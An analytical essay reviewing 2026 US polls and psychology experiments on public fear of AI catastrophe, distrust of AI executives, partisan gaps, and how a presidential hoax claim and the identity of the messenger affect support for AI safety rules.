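Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Trump's hoax post of 14 September 2026. They found that most people still feared AI, distrusted the people who run AI companies and wanted rules.

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the results, published in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", and 25% were not. 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed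 this.

### How many people are afraid

The 73% includes people who are only somewhat concerned, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. Other pollsters used stricter measures. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of the more than 2,000 adults Politico polled in September saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 17% were "almost certain" AI could wipe us out and 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters feared that AI could run out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

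Far fewer people expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). So roughly a quarter of Americans think an AI catastrophe is likely, and perhaps another 40% think it possible enough to worry about.

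Many Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The hoax accusation is mostly about autonomous AI, so someone who came to believe that the extinction warnings were invented could still want rules to stop criminals from using AI to attack a power grid.

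### Before and after the hoax claim

Two pollsters each asked a question of their own both before and after Trump's post. In August, 36% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports that 39% said so in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, the highest share since the question was first used in March. The margin of error was 3 points, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release with the same title as the September one, found that 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September 53% did, which is practically the same.

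So fear of AI did not collapse after the post. But these numbers can't isolate the post's effect, because Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came in the same fortnight, and 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Those events may have frightened some people while Trump reassured others.

Opinion had also been souring for some time. In Quinnipiac's polls the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, on a question that also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. (Gallup's figure had been 40% in 2023, so some of this is a return to an earlier mood.)

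If the post changed minds, they were probably Republican ones, because people often take positions from their party's leader, which political scientists call following an elite cue. Republicans worry less than Democrats about AI, but they already did in March, when the parties were 21 points apart on being "very concerned". In an Economist poll of 18 to 21 September, they were 24 points apart on whether AI's risks are "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two questions are too different to show that the gap grew. The gap almost disappears when milder concern is counted too. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) found that about 85% of people in each party thought AI at least somewhat risky for society.

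Three more polls give party figures from after Trump's post. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, taken through web panels on 15 and 16 September, the two days after the post. The one-page release doesn't name the pollster, so it deserves less weight than the others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which ran from 24 to 28 September and used a panel recruited to represent the whole population. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) gives party figures from the October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

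| View | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 19–23 March | 49% | 42% | 28% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | July | 85% | 87% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 15–16 September | 80% | 77% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
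| AI's risks are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September | about 75% | not given | about 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | early October | 80% | not given | 61% | International Business Times |

Republicans and Democrats agree most on mild statements that nearly everyone can accept, such as that AI is somewhat risky or that safety matters more than innovation. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to say that the danger is very serious or that development should be slower, and about four in ten Republicans did not back stricter regulation. Politico's poll shows the same pattern among people who voted in 2024. Trump voters were less likely than Kamala Harris voters to see at least a moderate risk to humanity (60% against 70%), and the gap was wider on support for a pause in development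 (44% against 58%).

Still, most Republicans had not followed Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of them approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. While 73% put safety first, only 28% thought he did. In early October, a third of Republican voters said his administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. A few weeks is a short time for his view to spread, though, and the 42% who were unsure could still adopt it.

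### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans directly whether AI risk claims are a hoax. The closest question is from a Politico poll in which, according to Landymore, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. Landymore doesn't give the wording or the other answer options, so the remaining 74% may include many people who weren't sure. Politico published the results on 16 September, and some or all of the interviews may have taken place before Trump's post. Politico also asked about a marketing stunt, not a conspiracy, so how many Americans believe in a plot is unknown.

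Still, some people who think the warnings are a marketing stunt must support regulation anyway. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, only 14% of people opposed independent safety standards or had no opinion. If 26% of Americans think the warnings are a stunt, at least 12% must think so and still support the standards. That is nearly half of those who think the warnings are a stunt, and the true share is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that everyone in the 14% thinks so too. The estimate is rough because the two polls had different samples.

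In an older question, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether people exaggerate how big a deal AI is. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described the results in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Some 21% thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it really is, 36% thought the descriptions were about right, and another 36% thought people were making it a smaller deal than it is. But the question covers AI in general, so people who find chatbots disappointing would answer "bigger deal" along with people who think the extinction talk is invented. Someone who expects mass unemployment might answer "smaller deal" without believing any of the warnings about extinction.

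People who explain in their own words why they reject an AI risk claim seem to talk about the danger rather than about who is warning of it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, studied responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI executives had signed the statement, an open letter, that spring. In a first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The researchers then put it to a new sample, of whom about 31% disagreed, and sorted those people's written explanations into themes.

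The most common reason, given by 36% of the objectors, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI wasn't a threat yet. One had written a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and observed that "here we are 39 years later". Smaller groups said that people would always control AI (9%), that its benefits were too great (9%), that it wasn't capable of such harm (5%) or that the idea came from science fiction (3%). The list of themes doesn't include suspicion of the people who signed the statement, even though it includes one that only two people raised, that AI has no physical body. One respondent did think governments using AI on their own citizens were a greater danger than rogue AI, which is close to Strom's worry about state control.

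Two explanations could reconcile this with Politico's 26%. Suspicion may have grown between 2023 and 2026, as the companies became richer and the accusation that the warnings are marketing became famous. Or people may accept the accusation when a pollster offers it but rarely think of it themselves. In that case, it explains less of why people reject the warnings than its popularity suggests, though a well-funded campaign could also prompt people to think of it.

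### Distrust of companies, governments and AI scientists

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% answered "not so much". People seem to suspect the companies of carelessness more often than of exaggeration. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, nearly three times the share who called the warnings a stunt in Politico's poll.

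Most people who distrust the companies also want rules. Since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents distrusted the leaders and 86% supported the standards, at least 60% must have done both, which is about four in five of those who distrust the leaders. It is harder to say whether distrust makes people *more* likely to want rules, because the quarter who trust the leaders could be just as keen. To find out, an analyst would need to compare the two groups' answers and allow for party, age and general fear of AI. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey found that people's views on whether AI would do more good than harm were associated with their support for regulating it or pausing research. This suggests that if the hoax accusation persuaded people AI was harmless, support for rules would fall.

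Americans trust ordinary businesses little more than they trust AI developers. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Republicans are the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35%. That drop gives the administration's hands-off policy a weaker base of support among its own voters.

Americans don't have much faith in the government either. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that in a January 2026 Fox News poll, 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. Trust was slightly higher in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, where 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust. CBS News' *Most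 Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that most Democrats and independents share that doubt, while Republicans are divided. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI.

Yet most people want this government to do more. In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adult citizens told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that it had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said it wasn't doing enough, up from 69% a year earlier. If 64% of Americans lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and 86% want safety standards, then at least about half hold both views. For example, Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, is angry that Trump won't regulate AI companies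 but thinks that everyone in Washington is "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves".

This fits Aghion and colleagues' prediction that people who distrust business will want rules even from a government they rate poorly. It is not a strong test, because Quinnipiac asked about "independent" standards without specifying who would write or enforce them. Someone who dislikes both Washington and the AI companies could imagine a body independent of both. When Reuters/Ipsos asked voters about stricter *government* regulation, support was lower than 86% even among Democrats. The difference may come partly from the samples and methods and partly from the word "government".

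Distrust of AI scientists is a different problem, because many of the people giving the warnings are scientists. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2025, Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that AI scientists were rated lowest, and that their ratings did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025 as people became used to AI.

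The low ratings were mainly for prudence, because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. This concern about recklessness is consistent with most of the warnings. It's also unclear whether respondents took "AI scientists" to mean the people building the systems or critics such as Hinton and Bengio, and a person might distrust the first group because they believe the second. Walter and colleagues also found that the parties differed less in their views of AI scientists than in their views of climate scientists or of scientists in general. Walter concluded that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The president has since called the danger a hoax, so views of AI scientists may become more divided by party.

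### Why a popular cause has low priority

The public has supported AI rules far more than it has prioritized them. In The Argument's June poll, 27% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high.

Based on these three numbers, roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue (about 2 points out of 27), compared with between 5% and 6% of other voters (about 4 points out of 73). Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a voting issue. At least in June, then, the hoax accusation could have talked many voters out of believing in extinction without much changing how many ranked AI as a top issue. Most of those who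 ranked it that high did not expect extinction, so they must have had other concerns, such as jobs.

One explanation is that people don't fully believe what they tell pollsters. A respondent can say that extinction is likely without giving anything up, as can a chief executive writing an essay. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. In most industries, voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which have had the most contact with AI. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The objections that Rethink Priorities collected in 2023, that other problems were more urgent and that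 AI was not yet a threat, are also consistent with this explanation.

Other people may believe in the danger but think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, expects self-driving trucks to take his job and brings up the film *Terminator*, but adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Distrust of politicians probably encourages this attitude. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans say their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each party say neither would. Even frightened voters have no reason to choose a party based on AI if they see no difference between the two, and politicians then have little to gain from making it a priority. Distrust can therefore hold back regulation without reducing support for it.

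The 6% figure may be out of date. The June poll came before the July breach and the alarm in September, and AI has since become a bigger election issue, partly because of anger about data centres. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known people warning about AI, said in October that AI wasn't most Americans' main concern, and that it shouldn't be.

### How support changes when rules have a price

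Almost everyone favours safety when it appears to have no drawbacks. Pollsters in autumn 2026 did mention some drawbacks, and the answers depended heavily on which ones. Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for standards is impressive because the question mentioned that they might slow AI down. Support for stopping development is much lower. Given four options, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them only to slow down. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A law that makes companies test their models therefore starts with much broader support than a moratorium.

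Of the possible drawbacks of AI safety rules, falling behind China divides people most. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before innovation while 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Quinnipiac did not ask which they would give up. Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk to humanity. Americans were split, though most thought the risk was real, and Trump's supporters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. Opponents of a safety law may therefore do better by talking about China than by calling the danger a hoax, since the China argument also works on people who fear AI.

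None of these pollsters seems to have told people the arguments against a particular bill before asking for their view. Voters would hear those arguments in a real dispute, and many have no firm opinion yet. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, about a third of respondents didn't say whether slowing AI down would be good or bad, and half didn't say whether AI's effect on society was positive or negative. A campaign for or against a law would be most likely to sway these people.

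## Experiments on who warns about AI and how

Polls record what people think of AI executives, but to learn whether an executive's warning changes anyone's mind, researchers have to give people a warning and measure how they respond. The closest evidence on warnings from AI companies comes from two dial tests that Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran in the summer of 2026, a few weeks before Coxon's resignation and Trump's hoax post.

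### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, a small group listens to a script while each person turns a dial, or moves a slider on a screen, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. A computer averages the readings second by second, so the researchers can see how the group reacted to each sentence. A moderator then asks people why they reacted as they did.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, each with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July, participants heard the argument that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

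Between the rounds, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out, and Engagious rewrote the script, replacing the three executives with a description of the attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering in July now seemed real. The firm had expected to win people's confidence by talking about present-day problems and then move on to catastrophe. It had not expected to need an example of something that had already happened, though a careful listener should find a real break-in more convincing than an executive's word.

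However, the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the executives. Engagious did not assign people at random to hear each script, and it changed several things in the script at once. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Any of these changes could have made the audience friendlier. Even if the Hugging Face story caused all of the improvement, it might have worked just as well with the executives' names left in.

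The groups were also small, so a few unusual people could have swung the average. The summary gives no scores to support the firm's description of "sizable". And a dial records people's reactions in the moment, while passing a law requires support that lasts after people hear from its opponents.

In the July round, participants supported the six measures that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures were safety tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives backed these measures even though the executives' warning had not frightened them.

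In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Larger polls show a similar pattern. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked earlier in the year whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 77% of Democrats and only 53% of Republicans said yes. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which probably inflates support for an off switch but can't easily explain why the gap between the parties was 5 points on that question and 24 on regulation in general.

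Some liberals also had doubts because they expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would face no limits if the United States restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Experiments that vary the speaker

A better test would randomly assign readers to see the same warning attributed to different people. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI catastrophe that includes a company executive as one of the speakers and measures support for regulation. The closest experiments each lack something important.

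Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) compares speakers relevant to this question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. The post came from an AI company, scientists, a government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Participants then rated how credible the post was and how much they feared and trusted AI. The experiment did not measure support for regulation. Because it also varied the kind of risk, it split participants into twelve groups of about 53, or roughly 106 people for each speaker. With samples of that size, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences between, say, a company and a scientist. Chinese readers may also view companies and governments quite differently than American readers do.

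Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used a larger sample and asked about regulation, but their speakers had no obvious stake in AI. They assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, that it harms the environment, or nothing. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, reading that AI harms the environment lowered people's view of its environmental effect by 30 points when the message came from a journalist and by 28 when it came from a scientist. Of the many outcomes measured, the speaker clearly affected only how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it.

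Readers may still care who is speaking. A journalist reporting scientists' findings and a scientist reporting them directly both pass on the same science, and neither profits if readers believe it. People suspect AI companies because the companies stand to make money, and Brodeur and colleagues didn't test a speaker with money at stake.

The results on regulation are more useful. Bad news about AI and the environment moved beliefs by 29 points but support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5, from about 42. If warnings of catastrophe work the same way, even a very persuasive one will win few new supporters for a law. By the same logic, if a hoax accusation greatly reduced people's fear, the law would lose fewer supporters than one might expect.

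Some studies use real writers or speakers, but then the argument changes along with the person making it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read a randomly chosen passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, by the technologist Bill Joy, or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A fourth group read a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Russell summarises the technical worry, Joy writes mostly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner tells a vivid story set in the near future, so a difference between their readers could come from the author or from the text.

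In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and showed them quotations from well-known people with the names removed.

| Who said it (respondents were not told) | What the quotation argues | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
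| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape so its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

None of these quotations warns of extinction, and Altman's is cheerful. But the survey gives a baseline for how much people agree with each text when its author isn't named. Someone could repeat it with the names attached to see how much Altman's name lowers agreement, or how much the Pope's raises it. One respondent commented that AI "was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves." The companies' warnings had persuaded at least that person, who took them as a confession rather than as expert advice.

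The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher would need about 1,500 people for each version of the warning to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in support for a law. Five versions, attributed to Amodei, Bengio, a former employee, a Republican senator and a bishop, plus a control group that read no warning, would take about 9,000 people. Without the control group, the experiment couldn't distinguish discounting from backfire. Political scientists have already run larger experiments on AI messages.

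### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

One of those larger experiments tested the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people in three studies between February and June 2024, most of them American and 1,500 British. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five news headlines with short introductions, which were all about AI as an existential threat, all about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits.

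On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but people had read only a few headlines. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the same people rated those harms as slightly more likely, and both differences nearly disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the questions with 4,800 new participants. In that study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

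So the distraction charge seems to be wrong about ordinary readers, but it could still be right about governments. A person can easily worry about two things, whereas a legislature has limited days and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this distinction and notes that the experiments don't show what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's complaint was about European policy papers and negotiations, so a survey of readers can't refute it.

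### Fear, hope and belief that rules work

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes an experiment by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, which found that a frightening message can raise concern and lose credibility at the same time. The experiment randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

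The fearful article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the existential risk "extremely low", and the share who called it "extremely high" rose from 2% to 9%. But readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which weakened the effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased it most, though its lead over the others could be chance. Johanna attributes its success partly to its credibility and partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work. That makes sense if support for a law depends on confidence in the regulator as well as on the risk. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a pause in AI development, which requires less faith in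 an agency's skill.

The finding about confidence deserves some caution. The experiment randomly assigned articles but not feelings or beliefs, so people who already trusted regulators may have reacted differently for other reasons. It used only one article of each kind, so some feature other than tone might have made the difference. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. If the finding holds, it matters a good deal for AI companies, whose leaders often describe an enormous danger in detail but say much less about how a regulator would control it.

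### The case for concrete harms

Some campaigners conclude that they should say little to the public about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI's risks, so they are not trying to play those risks down.

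In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

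This method ranks messages against each other, so one has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive. It doesn't show whether any message changed what people thought or did. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. For example, a single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health.

The experiments that measured changes in belief don't fit well with the idea that people push the subject away. Extinction headlines made Hoes and Gilardi's readers more concerned about catastrophe, and Johanna's readers said they were more likely to look for further information after reading the fearful article. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence that their three mechanisms apply to AI. Their ranking is better evidence of people's political priorities than of their beliefs. People can come to believe that AI might kill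 everyone and still choose to sign a petition about jobs, just as most voters who expected extinction in The Argument's June poll did not rank AI among their top issues.

They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion even though no such war had ever happened. They answer that audiences already had Hiroshima and the bombed cities of Europe to help them imagine it. By that reasoning, the Hugging Face attack, nine months after their survey, may have given AI risk a small precedent. Participants in Engagious's August groups were willing to take catastrophe seriously once they had heard about a specific real incident. Extinction messages may therefore have failed in 2025 because they were abstract rather than because they were about extinction.

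Among the catastrophic themes, weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk. The weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A conservative who is not worried about rogue AI may still worry about terrorists using AI to build a weapon.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They warn that the effort could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk in public only about children also give their opponents good reason to accuse them of a hidden aim, a danger that matters more when suspicion is common. Engagious's script avoids this by starting with jobs and children and then openly stating the fear of catastrophe.

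### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists studied untrustworthy speakers long before AI executives gave warnings. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read a statement about the courts. Some believed it came from a public official, and others from Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, a convicted drug dealer. When Napolitano argued for more lenient courts, the students' opinions shifted slightly the other way. When he argued for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the official.

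The two cases differed in whether Napolitano stood to gain, not in how much reason the students had to like him. A large majority of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so the question is whether listeners think Amodei's calls for a slowdown go against his interests, like a dealer asking for tougher courts, or serve them, like a dealer asking for lenient ones.

Trump and Sacks disagree about whether regulation would hurt Anthropic. If the rules would bankrupt the companies, as Trump suggests, Amodei is like the dealer asking for tougher courts. If they would hold back Anthropic's rivals, as Sacks claims, he is more like a dealer who wants tougher sentences for other dealers. The same warning should persuade a listener who accepts Trump's premise but not one who accepts Sacks's. Opponents of regulation can therefore weaken a company's warning without disputing the danger, by convincing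 people that the company would profit from being believed.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for doubting a speaker. Listeners may suspect that the speaker is misrepresenting the facts to please an audience or gain something (reporting bias), or that the speaker is sincere but has a view of the facts distorted by their background (knowledge bias). In the experiment, people read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech was more persuasive when it contradicted what they expected from the politician's background or audience, because they then assumed that the facts had compelled him to say it.

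Both kinds of doubt apply to AI companies. Critics who call the warnings marketing allege reporting bias, meaning that executives exaggerate to sell. Knowledge bias is alleged by people who say that AI researchers have spent too long among others who fear AI, for instance in effective altruism. A costly signal can counter only the charge of reporting bias.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's result also suggests that warnings lose force as people come to expect them. Musk and Amodei have both warned about AI for years, so people learn little from another warning by either of them. Listeners would find it much harder to explain away a warning from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who plays the danger down. Senator Cruz's remark that the risk was "scary as hell" may also be harder for conservatives to explain away, since they don't expect a Republican to want more federal rules. No experiment has tested warnings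 from Huang or Cruz.

### Speakers who ignore their own advice

AI companies that warn of catastrophe keep building the technology they warn about, much as some climate researchers fly to conferences. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked people to imagine a climate researcher who recommends using less energy, and told them whether the researcher personally used a lot or a little. People found the heavy energy user less credible and were less willing to follow the advice.

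In a later paper, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), the same team found that a speaker's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies the speaker recommended. A carbon tax would work equally well whoever proposed it, but people may reason that a speaker who won't make a small sacrifice can't really believe in the danger. Support fell much less if the speaker had once had a large footprint but had since reduced it.

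This resembles the position of an AI company more closely than the Napolitano experiment does, and in some ways the company is worse placed. One researcher's flights make no noticeable difference to the climate, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the systems they describe as dangerous. But the companies have a better excuse, because they can say that if they stopped alone, less careful competitors would carry on, so only a rule binding everyone would help. Listeners who find this persuasive may see no hypocrisy, while to others it sounds like the argument polluters make against cutting their emissions unilaterally.

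If the result about reformed speakers also applies to AI companies, a company could regain some credibility by visibly slowing down, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in late 2026. But the reformed speakers in Attari, Krantz and Weber's research had changed a habit, and people may not see a short delay before the same work resumes as reform.

### Whether company alarm backfires

None of these experiments shows that a warning from an AI company makes people less worried about AI. The closest result to a backfire is the slight shift away from Napolitano's position when he, a disreputable speaker, argued for lenient courts, which would plainly have served him. People who think AI executives are crooks and that safety rules serve their business might react the same way. Engagious can't rule this out, because it had no group that heard the July script without the executives' warning.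 If the warning did backfire among its conservatives, the effect was not strong enough to turn them against the six measures.

Conservatives, then, most likely discounted AI companies' warnings heavily in July 2026. The warning took up time in the script that a better argument could have used. Trump's post in September may have since made conservatives more suspicious by giving them a new reason to dismiss the executives.

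Warnings from AI companies worked fairly well with liberals, which is surprising given how many writers on the left call them marketing. Liberals may believe Altman's warnings without trusting him. People who already think AI companies are reckless will easily accept the companies' admission that their product is dangerous. One survey respondent, for example, wrote that AI's creators had called it a mistake. If so, the warnings mostly strengthen the views of people who already wanted rules and add few new supporters.

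The mood may have changed again after the summer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published a few days after Coxon resigned, reports that people outside the AI laboratories increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm. It compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The reported shift is a journalist's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the public had by then heard warnings from an employee who had resigned, and not only from executives who were still in their jobs.

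## Experiments on spreading and answering conspiracy claims

Trump's post gave Americans a reason to ignore AI warnings no matter who issued them. No published experiment seems to have measured how his hoax claim affects people's views of AI, but psychologists have tested similar accusations about vaccines and climate change.

### What hearing a conspiracy claim does

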